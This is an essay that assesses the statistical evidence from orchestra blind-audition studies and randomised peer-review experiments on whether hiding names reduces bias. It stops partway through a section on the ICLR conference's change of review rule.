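The data scientist Jonatan Pallesen opened the dispute with a blog post, *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*. He pointed out that the raw comparison favours men in blind auditions, the opposite of what most people think the study found. He acknowledged that a difference in who applied could explain this. But he thought the samples of musicians who auditioned both with and without a screen were too small to support any conclusion, and he found no statistically significant evidence that blind auditions help women.

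Pallesen also objected to the number of tests. Of the eight p-values printed with the main results, only the 0.042 for the finals is below the usual threshold of 0.05. With eight tests, there is a fair chance of getting one such result by luck. The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for this problem, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which gives about 0.34.

Pallesen's correction is somewhat harsh, because the eight tests are really four, each run with and without controls. Multiplying 0.042 by four gives 0.17, which is still far from significant. The 0.042 also concerns women's own gain, so the result was weaker evidence of discrimination than Pallesen assumed, even before he corrected it.

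He overlooked a statistically significant result in women's favour. To check their guesses about names, Goldin and Rouse repeated the analysis using census figures for how often each name belongs to a woman. In that check, the relative gain in the preliminaries was 13.9 points with a standard error of 6.6, just past the conventional threshold for significance. But the loss in the semifinals also became significant, at 24.2 points with a standard error of 12.0, and the gain in the finals shrank by half.

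Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, read the paper after seeing Pallesen's post. He had trouble finding where the 50 percent figure came from, and then objected that nobody should put such a figure in a conclusion without its standard error. Goldin and Rouse had defended their estimates by saying that almost all were "economically significant", meaning large enough to matter. Gelman replied, in remarks quoted by Hot Air, that this means nothing, because small samples and noisy data produce big numbers anyway. He did not blame them much, and called the year 2000 "the stone age in our understanding of statistical errors", as quoted in Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra*.

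Gelman is right about the finals. The standard error for those 67 person-rounds is 18 points, so an estimate had to be large, at least about 35 points, to be statistically significant.

Christina Hoff Sommers of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, brought the criticism to a wide audience in the *Wall Street Journal*. She added a different explanation to the statistical points, which The College Fix's *New research pokes holes in famous study on gender bias* reproduces. Orchestras may have adopted screens because attitudes to women were changing, and those attitudes, rather than the screens, may explain why women advanced. Women also advanced in law and medicine without screens, and at the Cleveland Orchestra, which never used one.

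### How large an effect the records could reveal

Pallesen concludes that the study offers no significant evidence that screens have an effect. Whether this suggests that screens do nothing depends on how small an effect the study could have detected.

Researchers usually want a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 to do so 80% of the time). The standard error for winning the job is 1.3 percentage points, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about 3.6 points or more. Fewer than 3% of candidates win, so the screen would have had to more than double a woman's chances for the study to be likely to detect it.

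A true effect of one percentage point would be a great improvement for a woman whose chance in an open audition is 1.7%. But the study would have found such an effect significant only about 12% of the time, and would then have overestimated it, because only estimates of at least 2.5 points could count as significant. Goldin and Rouse say themselves that they had too little data, and they would have needed about 13 times as much to detect a one-point effect reliably.

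By the same arithmetic, the 95% confidence interval for the screen's effect on hiring runs from a loss of about 1.4 percentage points to a gain of about 3.6. The screen could have nearly eliminated a woman's chance of being hired, or tripled it, so the null result provides almost no evidence about whether screens worked.

Goldin and Rouse base their case on the evidence as a whole. A crude test of that argument is to average the four estimates for separate rounds, giving the more precise ones more weight. The average is a relative gain for women of about 6.5 points, with a standard error of about 5.5. This is close to the 4.1 points from the three orchestras that changed their policy. Overall, the evidence weakly supports the claim that screens helped women.

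More data might settle the matter, but the audition records are confidential, and Goldin and Rouse say they are not allowed to share them. Outside researchers therefore cannot check the coding or try another model on the musicians who auditioned both with and without a screen. The orchestras' rosters are public, but they list only the musicians who won auditions.

### Replies to the critics

Flam's column in The Japan Times defends the study, partly by arguing that its authors had been open about its limits. In it, Goldin explains that she and Rouse were especially interested in people who had auditioned both with and without a screen, because they offered a kind of natural experiment. The disputed percentage comes from that group and applies only to certain stages. This supports the reconstruction above but doesn't reduce the standard errors.

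Flam also argues that data too noisy to show an effect do not show that there was none, and the power calculation supports her. She distinguishes the study from psychology's laboratory findings that have not held up, because real orchestras adopted screens for their own reasons. That is true, but the sample is still small. She also cites two other studies, one of proposals for time on the Hubble telescope and one of computer code, in which women did better when the judges did not know their sex.

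Goldin and Rouse had already examined Sommers's point about attitudes by checking whether orchestras friendlier to women adopted screens earlier. They found that the share of women in an orchestra had no detectable influence on when it adopted them. The test is weak because it covers only 11 orchestras and the number of women is a poor measure of men's attitudes toward them. If an orchestra brought in a more open-minded committee and a screen in the same year, its results would look the same as if the screen alone had caused the change.

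The histories of individual orchestras are hard to reconcile with the view that the screen deserves most of the credit. Boston began using one in 1952, decades before the others, but still had no more than 12% women until about 1980. In Cleveland, the proportion of women rose greatly without a screen. At the New York Philharmonic, about 45% of new players were women under Zubin Mehta, the conductor from 1978 to 1990, who reportedly once said, "I just don't think women should be in an orchestra." The preliminaries there were blind but the finals were not, so he could see whom he was hiring. Goldin and Rouse cite George Seltzer, who wrote a book on performers and their union, for the view that the 45% suggests Mehta may have changed his mind. In their 1997 working paper, they estimated that the screen could explain between 30% and 55% of the rise in women's share of new players. They lowered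 this to about a third in the published article, and attributed another third to the growing number of women who auditioned.

### The semifinals

The semifinal result is the hardest in the study to fit into the popular story that blind auditions helped women. Women who had auditioned both blind and openly advanced from 57% of their open semifinals but only 38% of their blind ones. Goldin and Rouse report that the pattern holds across periods, instruments and orchestras.

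They suggest that it reflects a form of affirmative action. A committee that wants more women in the final may hesitate to advance a candidate it is unsure about from the preliminary. It hears her again in the semifinal, usually on the same day. Once it is confident that she is good enough, it can give her the benefit of the doubt, but only if it can see that she is a woman.

The idea is plausible, but Goldin and Rouse thought of it after seeing the result, and the records contain nothing that would test it. It also complicates the rest of their argument, because the same committees would have to be prejudiced against women in the preliminary and in favour of them a few hours later. The result could also be due to chance, as the estimate is 1.8 standard errors from zero. But a critic who dismisses the gain in the finals as noise has to dismiss the loss in the semifinals too, since the two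 estimates are about equally uncertain.

If the explanation is right, the screen made the semifinals more impartial and reduced the number of women who advanced. An Australian experiment found something similar on a larger scale. Reason, quoting Sommers, reports that in 2017 researchers in the Australian government gave more than 2,000 public-service managers résumés to choose from and hid the applicants' sex from a random subset of the managers. Hiding it made the managers less likely to shortlist women. Many senior managers had apparently been favouring women on purpose. Sommers presents this as contradicting Goldin and Rouse, but managers in Canberra in 2017 and conductors in 1975 may well have had opposite biases, and a screen removes bias in either direction.

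### Who comes to the audition

Goldin and Rouse's case depends on why the raw comparison goes against their conclusion. Their most precise estimates are the unfavourable ones. Without personal baselines, but with other controls, women in preliminary rounds did 6.7 points worse relative to men when there was a screen (standard error 2.8). The sign changes when the model compares each musician's own results with and without a screen. That comparison is better in principle because it holds constant much of what differs between players. But the change of sign also means that the women who came to blind auditions must have been weaker on average, which needs explaining.

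Screens may have encouraged more women to audition, which is the obvious explanation. In Droege's model, too, a screen can attract weaker players who hope to pass for better ones. Goldin and Rouse admit in a note, however, that they could not show that this had happened. In preliminaries with no semifinal to follow, women made up 36.7% of the candidates behind a screen and 32.7% of those without one. The difference is small compared with its margin of error, and blind auditions mostly came later, when more women were competing anyway.

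Later writers have missed this note. Goldin and Rouse did not establish that blind auditions increased the number of women who auditioned, but *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* (Fang and O'Flaherty, 2020) states that they did. The effect of a screen on who applies remains a conjecture.

Fang and O'Flaherty make a good argument that screens could help women partly by encouraging them to audition. Auditioning is expensive, and a musician who expects unfair treatment may not bother. If an orchestra with a fair jury took down a sign saying that no women need apply, more women would apply and more would get jobs, even though the jury had not changed. A screen could reassure women in the same way, and a study that compares the same musicians with and without a screen would miss that benefit.

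Screens also cover only part of the hiring process. Fang and O'Flaherty report that a 2014 Metropolitan Opera audition attracted 208 résumés but only 67 musicians played in the preliminary round, so the orchestra had turned away about two-thirds of the applicants before anyone played behind a screen. Many orchestras also have the winner play with them for a trial period, without a screen, before they offer the job.

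### Asian musicians, and the case against screens

Fang and O'Flaherty mainly wanted to find out whether screens had also helped Asian musicians. They used the rosters of eight orchestras whose screening dates they could establish, and identified Asian players by surname. Major orchestras had no Asian players before the 1950s and very few until around 1985, when the proportion began to climb.

Allowing for differences between orchestras and between years, they found that the share of Asian players was about 0.57 percentage points higher in orchestras with blind auditions, with a standard error of 0.14. That is roughly half a player in an orchestra of 100, at a time when few orchestras had more than five or six Asian players. They also estimated that orchestras hired about four times as many Asian musicians when auditions used a screen.

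These results are far more statistically significant than anything in Goldin and Rouse, but they are not necessarily more reliable. Fang and O'Flaherty had no records of who auditioned, so they could not compare the same musician's results with and without a screen, and they say they can't separate the effect of a fairer jury from that of more Asian applicants. Unlike Goldin and Rouse, they did not allow each orchestra its own trend. If Asian musicians were joining some orchestras faster than others for reasons unrelated to the screen, such as location, the estimated effect of the screen could wrongly include that difference. The standard errors may also be too small, because an orchestra's membership hardly changes from one year to the next, and 463 yearly observations of eight orchestras therefore contain much less information than 463 independent observations would.

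Concern for Black musicians has led people to argue both for and against screens. In 1968 the cellist Earl Madison brought a case against the New York Philharmonic, arguing that its auditions were discriminatory because it did not use a screen. Goldin and Rouse recount that the orchestra won the part of the case about permanent posts but lost the part about hiring substitutes. In July 2020 Anthony Tommasini, then the chief classical music critic of the *New York Times*, argued that orchestras should take the screens down. Black players were still very rare in orchestras, and he thought the best candidates were now so close in ability that an orchestra could consider race without lowering its standards.

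Madison and Tommasini wanted the same result but disagreed about how a jury would treat race if it could see the players. A screen helps a Black cellist if the jury would have held his race against him, and hurts him if it would have counted in his favour. Tommasini was also making a claim about the jury's task. Race is irrelevant if the jury has to choose the best performance, but it may be relevant if the jury has to build an orchestra that represents its city, and a screen would then hide information the jury needs.

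### Newer evidence from France

Nobody can rerun the American analysis, but a French team has done a comparable one. Parodi, Périvier and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, collected records of 12,521 performances from 13 French orchestras between 2001 and 2021. They asked whether the effect of screens on women's chances depends on the instrument. Women are common among flautists and violinists but very rare among trombonists, and the researchers suspected that juries had formed a picture of what a good trombonist looks like.

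The table shows the ratio of a woman's odds of advancing to a man's, calculated from the published coefficients. A ratio of 2 means her odds were twice his, and 0.5 means they were half his.

| Women's share of players on the instrument | Behind a screen | In open view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2.0 |

When the jury could see the players, it favoured whichever sex was more common on the instrument, but the rarer sex had the advantage when a screen hid the players. The screen made little difference on instruments played by similar numbers of men and women. The coefficient for the reversal is 2.6 times its standard error, which makes it statistically stronger than any of the main results in the American study.

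The study by Parodi and colleagues also has weaknesses. They excluded first rounds, where many candidates were plainly not good enough, and any round that followed an open one. They then kept one performance per musician, chosen at random, which left 1,339 of the 12,521 performances. They gave reasons for each step, but other defensible choices might have produced a different result. They also compared different musicians with each other, assuming that nobody chooses competitions based on whether there is a screen. They argue that players enter every competition they can because permanent jobs are so scarce.

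The French result is another reason to be wary of a single figure for the effect of screens on women. A screen would help women auditioning on trombone and men auditioning on flute. Most of Goldin and Rouse's estimates are averages over all instruments, so such opposite effects would partly cancel out.

Parodi and colleagues explain the blind results by what happens long before the audition. They argue that girls who take up the trombone meet more discouragement than boys do, so the mediocre ones give up sooner, and the women who reach an audition are better on average than the men. The same applies to men who play the flute. If that is right, a jury that marked down women trombonists because it treated sex as a clue to quality drew the wrong conclusion, since their sex was, if anything, evidence that they were good.

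## Randomised experiments in peer review

Goldin and Rouse studied orchestras that chose when to use a screen, so the blind and open rounds may have differed in other ways too. Journal editors can address this problem by choosing at random which reviewers see the authors' names. They can also send the same manuscript to both groups, whereas a musician never plays an excerpt exactly the same way twice. Researchers have run such experiments for more than thirty years.

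### One manuscript under different names

The Scientist's *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige* (2016) describes an experiment in which Kanu Okike and colleagues had 119 reviewers for an orthopaedic journal assess a mock manuscript containing five subtle, deliberate mistakes. Half the reviewers saw no author names. The others saw two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons named as the authors. Of the reviewers who saw the names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who didn't.

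In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber and colleagues (2022) used a real finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher, so they could put either name on it. Each of 534 reviewers saw the laureate's name, the junior author's name or no name. With no name, 48% of reviewers recommended rejection. The laureate's name lowered this to 23%, and the junior author's name raised it to 65%. Reviewers seem to have counted an unknown name against the paper, not just a famous name in its favour.

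Every reviewer in such an experiment reads the same paper, so its content can't explain the difference. But the sample contains only one paper, however many people review it. Blind reviewers were almost evenly split over whether to reject the paper in Huber's experiment, so a name could have a large effect on the rejection rate. A name would matter less for a paper that nearly everyone would accept or reject. The two named authors were also about as far apart in prestige as academics can be, while most submissions come from people somewhere in between. The 42-point gap is therefore good evidence that status bias exists, but it doesn't reliably show how much that bias changes what a typical journal publishes.

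Researchers also can't tell from a single manuscript which reviewers judged better. If laureates usually write good papers, a reviewer who trusts the name may be drawing a sensible inference, which economists call accurate statistical discrimination. To find out, researchers need many papers of differing quality and a later measure of how good each one was.

### Trials on real submissions

The economist Rebecca Blank ran an early trial at the *American Economic Review*, which randomly assigned incoming papers to single-blind review, where referees see the author's name, or double-blind review, where they don't. She reported in 1991 that referees were more critical under double-blind review and that the journal accepted fewer of those papers. *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025) reanalyses Blank's acceptance rates for 1,088 papers. The journal accepted about 23.5% of papers from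 the top 20 universities under single-blind review and 19.1% under double-blind review. For papers from lower-ranked universities, the rates were 9.9% and 7.6%.

Hiding names therefore narrowed the gap only slightly, from 13.5 percentage points to 11.5, and authors from the top universities remained about two and a half times as likely to be accepted. If each kind of review received about half the papers, the standard error of the two-point change is roughly 4.5 points, so the change could easily be chance. Blank found the biggest loss among authors at universities just below the very top, whose acceptance rate fell from 20.9% to 13.4%. The rate at the most prestigious universities hardly moved. Perhaps referees recognised the most eminent economists anyway, or those economists' papers were good enough not to need the name.

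Blank's trial compared different papers, whereas Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, had each paper reviewed both with and without authors' names. They randomly divided the reviewers for a computer science conference into a group that saw names and a group that didn't, and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group. After adjusting for the blind reviewers' scores of the same papers, they found that a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation from reviewers who saw names by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. A famous author would therefore raise a paper's chance of a favourable recommendation from 30% to about 41%.

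These estimates depend on how well the blind scores measure a paper's quality. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh showed in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* that the statistical test can find bias where none exists, for example when those scores are noisy. Suppose that famous authors' papers really are better, and that the average of two blind scores captures only 37% of the variation in quality. One would expect this figure if reviewers agree as little as they did at the conference Uchida studied. Adjusting for that average then removes only 37% of the real difference between famous authors' papers and the rest, and the remaining 63% looks like favouritism.

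Reviewers at the computer science conference could also bid for the papers they wanted to review. Those who saw the names were more likely to bid for papers from top institutions, so they may have differed from the same paper's blind reviewers in other ways too. Neither problem proves the result wrong, since Stelmakh and colleagues showed only that a false positive was possible. But both make the odds multipliers less reliable than one would expect from a randomised experiment.

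### The Functional Ecology trial

The journal *Functional Ecology* ran a much larger trial from 2019 to 2022. All authors had to submit an anonymised manuscript, and the journal added a title page with the authors' details to a random half. Reviewers in both groups therefore read papers written to be anonymous. The journal received 3,739 submissions and sent 1,432 out for review.

*Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (Fox, Meyer and Aimé, 2023) found that papers did worse on average when reviewers didn't know who had written them. Reviewers rated them lower, and editors were less likely to invite a revision or resubmission. The drop was mainly in papers by authors from countries where people speak English well and from countries with a high human development index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. These papers did much better than others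 when reviewers could see the names, but only about as well when they couldn't. Hiding the names made no difference to how women did relative to men.

The equal results under blind review suggest that poor English did not cause the gap, since blind reviewers could see the English just as well. But reviewers saw only the papers that editors sent them. Hilda Bastian, in *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review* (PLOS Blogs, 2023), noted from the trial's data that editors were more likely to send out papers from highly developed or English-speaking countries. Papers from elsewhere may have faced stricter screening before they reached reviewers, which would help explain why blind reviewers rated them just as well. The other 2,307 submissions were never reviewed, so blinding the reviewers could not help their authors.

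Bastian accepts that hiding names seems to have reduced prestige bias in the first round of review, but she has less confidence than Fox and colleagues in the evidence and the size of the effect. All three researchers edited the journal they were studying, and they published the results in it. She could find no analysis plan from before the trial, so readers can't tell which comparisons the researchers had intended. The researchers also ran the trial for three years instead of the planned two and did not explain why in the paper.

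Bastian's most serious objection is to how the trial defined success. An editor could invite a revision, reject the paper but allow a new submission, or reject it outright. The researchers combined the first two outcomes in their main analyses, although the journal eventually publishes nearly all papers in the first group and only "many" in the second. Bastian points out that one of the results on prestige is statistically significant for the combined outcome but not for invitations to revise alone. The researchers did not follow the papers to publication, so the trial shows more about whose papers survive the first decision than about whose are published.

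### Earlier trials and the NIH experiment

Bastian lists ten randomised trials of hiding authors' names at journals, though she leaves out Blank's. Most of the ten found no effect, and *Functional Ecology*'s is the only large trial among them that found a substantial effect. The three biggest earlier trials on her list were all at medical journals, with 118, 127 and 467 manuscripts. A 2016 meta-analysis that pooled them found no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports or the rejection rate, but its margin of error was wide.

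These null results are weak evidence about bias. Hiding names could help some authors and hurt others without changing the overall rejection rate, and the older trials were often designed to improve the quality of reviews, not to measure who gained. They were also too small to measure bias well. When a researcher splits a sample into two equal groups and compares the effect of blinding on each, the standard error of the difference is about twice that of the overall effect, so a study needs about four times as many papers to estimate it as precisely.

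The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, wanted to know whether applicants' identities contributed to the lower scores of Black scientists. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers on peer review outcomes* (Nakamura et al., 2021) describes an experiment with 1,200 grant applications. Of these, 400 came from Black scientists, 400 from white scientists chosen to match them, and 400 from other white scientists. Reviewers assessed each application in its original form and in a version with the identifying details removed.

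White applicants scored better than matched Black applicants by 0.20 standard deviations when reviewers saw the original applications, and by 0.10 when they saw redacted versions. The gap narrowed because white applicants' scores got worse, while Black applicants' scores did not change. One explanation is a halo effect, in which reviewers had been giving white applicants credit for who they were. Another is that applicants had written for readers who would know their names, so redaction hurt those who were good at presenting their own record. *Functional Ecology* avoided this problem by having everyone write anonymously from the start.

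### Whether hiding names costs accuracy

These trials cannot show whether blind reviewers judge better or worse, because none compared the reviews with what later became of the work. Two newer studies made that comparison.

Timothy Pleskac and colleagues ran their experiment at the 2018 meeting of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, whose members study how people make choices. Ballantyne and Celniker cite this conference study in favour of blinding. The researchers randomly divided 113 reviewers into two groups, only one of which saw authors' names. At least three reviewers from each group rated each of the 530 submissions, using abstracts of about 600 words. The conference included 108 of the submissions as talks. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* reports that both groups' ratings predicted later publication about equally well.

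The supplement to that paper, Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues' *Single- vs. double-blind review* (2025), reports that journals had published 276 of the 530 submissions by March 2025. When the researchers used both ratings together to predict publication, the blind rating contributed more. The rating by reviewers who saw the names contributed more to predicting the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite its articles. In both cases the margins of error overlap widely, so neither kind of review has a clear advantage.

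The researchers also recruited 30 people to rate the talks at the conference. Neither kind of review predicted those ratings, the size of the audience or the number of questions. Only highly rated submissions became talks, though, and reviewers' scores can't predict much among submissions they all liked. Both kinds of review did predict the judges' ratings of student posters, which included many submissions that hadn't been selected as talks.

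"About equally well" is compatible with a sizeable difference. The researchers calculated that their least sensitive test could reliably detect a difference between two correlations only if it was about 0.20 or larger. The correlation between reviewers' scores and later success is so weak that a drop of 0.20 could remove most of it. The regressions are more sensitive, but the study provides stronger evidence against a collapse in accuracy than against a modest decline.

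In 2019, the economist Haruka Uchida ran an experiment at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. She randomly assigned 245 reviewers either to see authors' names or not to see them, and gave each of the 657 submissions two reviewers from each group. Reviewers read a short description and a two-page summary of each submission and scored it from 1 to 10. Uchida then followed the submissions for five years. Because reviewers couldn't choose their group and each submission was scored both with and without names, the experiment avoids the main weaknesses of the computer science study.

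| Applicant | Average score, names shown | Average score, names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Not a student | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Student | 5.73 | 5.74 |
| From a top-20 institution | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| From a lower-ranked institution | 5.62 | 5.59 |
| Man | 6.04 | 5.85 |
| Woman | 5.82 | 5.76 |

Hiding the names lowered the scores of senior applicants and those from top institutions, and barely changed anyone else's, much as at the NIH. If reviewers who see the names give each paper the score it deserves plus a bonus or penalty for the author, the results look more like a bonus for the favoured groups than a penalty for the others. But blind reviewers may be harsher in general. If so, blinding would also have removed a penalty on students, and the harsher scoring would have hidden it. This ambiguity affects the change in each group's scores, but not the gap between the groups.

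That gap shrank from 0.53 points to 0.18 for students, and from 0.79 to 0.54 for applicants from lower-ranked institutions. Uchida calls the first reduction significant and the second marginally so, but she made four comparisons. Corrected for this, her p-values are 0.07 for student status and 0.18 for institution. The effect on acceptances is clearer for students than for institutions. If the conference had used only the scores of reviewers who saw the names, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to be accepted than other applicants. With only the blind scores, the difference would have been 1 point. The gap between institutions would hardly have changed at the conference's actual acceptance rate of about 60%, but it would have narrowed from 17 points to 7 if the conference had accepted 30%.

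Five years later, 71% of the submissions had at least one citation and 55% had appeared in a journal. Uchida ranked the papers by their scores and by their citations. Under both blind and non-blind review, papers that reviewers ranked 10 places higher out of 100 ranked an average of 2.6 places higher by citations. When papers were ranked by publication, weighted by the standing of the journal, the difference was 2.2 places for blind scores and 1.8 for non-blind scores. The scores predicted both outcomes only weakly, and hiding the names did not make them less predictive.

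She also compared citations to the papers that each kind of review would have accepted. Her best estimate is that blinding caused no loss, and she ruled out a loss of more than 5 citations per paper. She describes 5 citations as about a tenth of a standard deviation, but the standard deviation is large because a few papers collect hundreds of citations. The average is only about 26, so a loss of 5 would be nearly a fifth of the average. A moderate loss would therefore still fit the data.

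If researchers are slower to cite unknown authors, citation counts will understate the quality of those authors' papers and overstate the accuracy of reviewers who favour famous names. Uchida argues that her results would then underestimate the benefits of blinding. Acceptance to the conference might also have brought a paper more citations, so she compared papers just above and just below the cut-off for acceptance and found no significant difference in their later success.

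Reviewers at both conferences read only short accounts of the work. In the economists' models, a name is most useful when the work itself reveals little, so blinding should have made the reviewers' judgments worse. It didn't, and Uchida's data suggest this was because even a two-page summary contained most of what reviewers could have learned from the institution. Submissions from lower-ranked institutions later received about 12 fewer citations than those from the top 20, but among submissions with similar content, the difference was only about 2 and was not statistically significant.

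### Why reviewers favoured some names

If the names of senior researchers didn't help reviewers find better papers, reviewers must have favoured senior researchers for some other reason. Uchida tried to separate the possible reasons by finding out what reviewers believed. In 2024 she returned to the same conference and asked reviewers to predict how many citations each submission would have in five years and whether a journal would publish it. She also asked how engaging the talk would be, and how much the conference and the author would gain from it.

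She treats two submissions as similar in content if blind reviewers rate them equally, then compares how non-blind reviewers scored students and other applicants with similar submissions. A single blind score is a noisy measure of content, the problem that Stelmakh and colleagues identified, so she uses the submission's other blind score to correct for the noise. She makes the same comparison for later citations and publications, and for what reviewers predicted. She also estimates how much a reviewer's score rises with each prediction, so that she can convert differences in predictions into points on the ten-point scale. The rest of the gap in scores is unexplained.

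The table shows how much each source contributes to the gap in named reviewers' scores. A negative number means the source lowered the scores of students or of applicants from lower-ranked institutions.

| Source of the gap | Students | Lower-ranked institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the submission | −0.17 | −0.54 |
| Real differences in later success | +0.08 | about 0 |
| Mistaken beliefs about later success | −0.13 | +0.06 |
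| Other objectives, such as an engaging talk | −0.33 | +0.25 |
| Unexplained | +0.10 | −0.49 |
| Total | −0.45 | −0.73 |

Reviewers were too pessimistic about students' work. They expected a student's submission to receive about 5 fewer citations than a similar one from a more senior researcher, but the true difference was about 0.5. Students' work was also 8 percentage points more likely to appear in a journal. Reviewers' expectations about talks had a larger effect on their scores, however. They expected students to give duller talks and marked them down for it.

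Whether that was a mistake depends on what reviewers were supposed to judge. The conference asked them about significance, originality, clarity and relevance to the audience. None of these is quite the same as whether the speaker will be engaging, though an organiser may well care about that too. In Ballantyne and Celniker's terms, the applicant's career stage would be irrelevant to assessing the research but possibly relevant to planning the programme. Uchida had no ratings of the talks, so she can't say whether the reviewers were right about students. Pleskac and colleagues did have ratings, but their comparison of talks by doctoral students and full professors is far too imprecise to show whether they were right.

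Most of the institutional gap reflects the content of the submissions, and neither beliefs about quality nor other objectives explain the rest. In her CEPR column, Uchida says what remains is consistent with a preference for top-ranked institutions or animus against the others. The evidence for this is thin, because the gap is only 0.19 points (standard error 0.18) once she accounts for content, and the unexplained part is also statistically indistinguishable from zero. The unexplained part looks large in the table only because it offsets the 0.25 points that applicants from lower-ranked institutions gained from other objectives.

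The student figures should also be read with caution. The differences between what reviewers expected of students and what happened are not statistically significant. The calculation also combines scores from 2019 with beliefs from 2024, and so assumes that reviewers' beliefs had not changed, even though the conference had moved to blind review in the meantime. The decomposition makes it unlikely that reviewers were using names to predict quality accurately, but it is less reliable as evidence of what they were doing instead.

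### Prestige, career stage and gender

In most of the experiments, a prestigious name or institution helped. The effect ranged from a 42-point difference between the two names on Huber's manuscript to a two-point change in Blank's study. The two studies that measured quality had surprisingly similar results for institutions. In Uchida's study, hiding names reduced the gap between top-20 and lower-ranked institutions by about 30%. In Pleskac's, it reduced the link between ratings and the prestige of the first author's institution by about the same proportion, before the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. In both, prestigious institutions kept most of their advantage when reviewers couldn't see where a submission came from.

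Career stage is a different kind of status from institutional prestige and fame, and unlike them it has no consistent effect. Reviewers who saw authors' names marked students down at Cosyne but seem to have favoured them at the decision-making conference. There, with other characteristics held constant, they rated submissions whose first author was a doctoral student about half a standard deviation higher than those led by a full professor, while blind reviewers rated the two about equally. Reviewers who saw names also favoured submissions with senior co-authors, so the best-placed submission may have been one from a promising student with a well-known supervisor.

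*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* found that reviewers who saw names favoured white first authors over Asian ones. If the conference had picked its 108 talks using those reviewers' ratings, 19 would have had an Asian first author, compared with 29 under the blind ratings. However, the statistical support is weak. According to the supplement, the effects for race, gender and the seniority of co-authors all lose significance in a conventional analysis that corrects for the number of comparisons.

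The results for gender do not form a pattern. Neither Blank nor Fox and colleagues found a significant difference in how blinding affected men and women. In Uchida's study, hiding names narrowed the gap between male and female applicants from 0.22 to 0.09 points, but slightly widened the gap between applications with male and female senior scientists in charge of the research. In Pleskac's study, male first authors had a slight advantage under both systems and a larger one under blind review, but having more male co-authors counted against a submission when names were hidden. If the conference had simply accepted the 108 best-rated submissions, 39 would have had female first authors under blind review and 35 under named review.

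Small samples explain part of this confusion. Women made up only 23% of the applicants in Uchida's study. She estimates that blinding raised women's acceptance rate relative to men's by 6 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 16. The *Functional Ecology* trial had more papers, but the researchers used a program to infer each author's gender from a first name, and Bastian doubts that this would reveal a bias if there were one. The trials don't support the idea that blind review reliably helps women. Their results are consistent with blinding helping women in some fields and hurting them in others, with the effects averaging out, as the effects of screens did across instruments in France.

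### Disagreement between reviewers

The effect of hiding names is small compared with the disagreement between reviewers. In Uchida's experiment, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper was 0.26 when both saw the names and 0.23 when neither did. At that level, two reviewers of the same paper typically differ by about two points on the ten-point scale, while hiding names lowered senior applicants' scores by about a third of a point.

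A paper's acceptance depends heavily on which reviewers it gets. At Cosyne, blind review would have rejected 30% of the papers that reviewers would have accepted if they could see the authors' names. Uchida estimates that about 25 of those 30 percentage points come from differences between individual reviewers. A second set of reviewers who could see the names would also have chosen many different papers. Hiding the names accounts for only the remaining 5 points or so.

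The same caution applies to the best-known result from Pleskac's study, that the two kinds of review agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions. Two random picks of 108 submissions from 530 would overlap by about 20%, and even two panels working under identical rules would not agree perfectly. If individual reviewers' ratings have a correlation of 0.25, roughly what Uchida found, two panels of three would agree on about 44% of the top submissions. The observed 40% is so close to this that hiding the names may have added almost nothing to the disagreement. Pleskac told INFORMS, for *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), that noise was the team's biggest surprise and that variation between reviewers was "by far the strongest effect we saw".

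Hiding names might make reviewers agree less, since they lose information they could all have relied on. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes an observational study in which reviewers disagreed more under double-blind review. Uchida found no significant change in disagreement, and her evidence is stronger because she assigned reviewers at random. Even if agreement did fall, that would not be enough to condemn blinding, because reviewers can agree just by favouring the same famous author, whatever the quality of the paper.

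A conference can reduce noise by using more reviewers. If individual reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.25, it would need about 12 reviewers per paper for the average scores of two separate panels to have a correlation of 0.8, and few conferences could recruit that many. Averaging more scores also doesn't remove a bias that the reviewers share. An unlucky author may do better with the next submission, but an author from an obscure university faces the same disadvantage every time. A small bias can therefore matter over a career even when luck decides most individual cases.

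Pleskac suggests that conferences could accept that review scores are noisy and hold a lottery among the highest-rated submissions. This would stop organisers from treating tiny differences in scores as meaningful, and might let in ideas that reviewers would otherwise miss. It would not replace blinding, because reviewers' scores would still decide which submissions entered the lottery.

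## Peer review in practice: rule changes, optional anonymity and guessed authors

Outside these trials, authors can post a paper online before submitting it, refuse to be anonymous or choose a different journal, and reviewers can guess who wrote it. Records from journals and conferences show this behaviour, often across thousands of papers. But, as with the orchestras' records, anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of hiding names.

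### ICLR's change of rule

The machine-learning conference ICLR showed reviewers the authors' names for its 2017 meeting and hid them from 2018 onward. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021) used ICLR's public records to compare the two systems. They measured a paper's prestige by how its authors' average citations ranked among that year's submissions.

In 2017, papers at the top of this ranking scored about 0.92 points higher on a ten-point scale than papers at the bottom. In 2018 and 2019, the gap was about 0.82. The standard error of the change is 0.23, so hiding names could have narrowed the gap by 60% or widened it by almost 40%.

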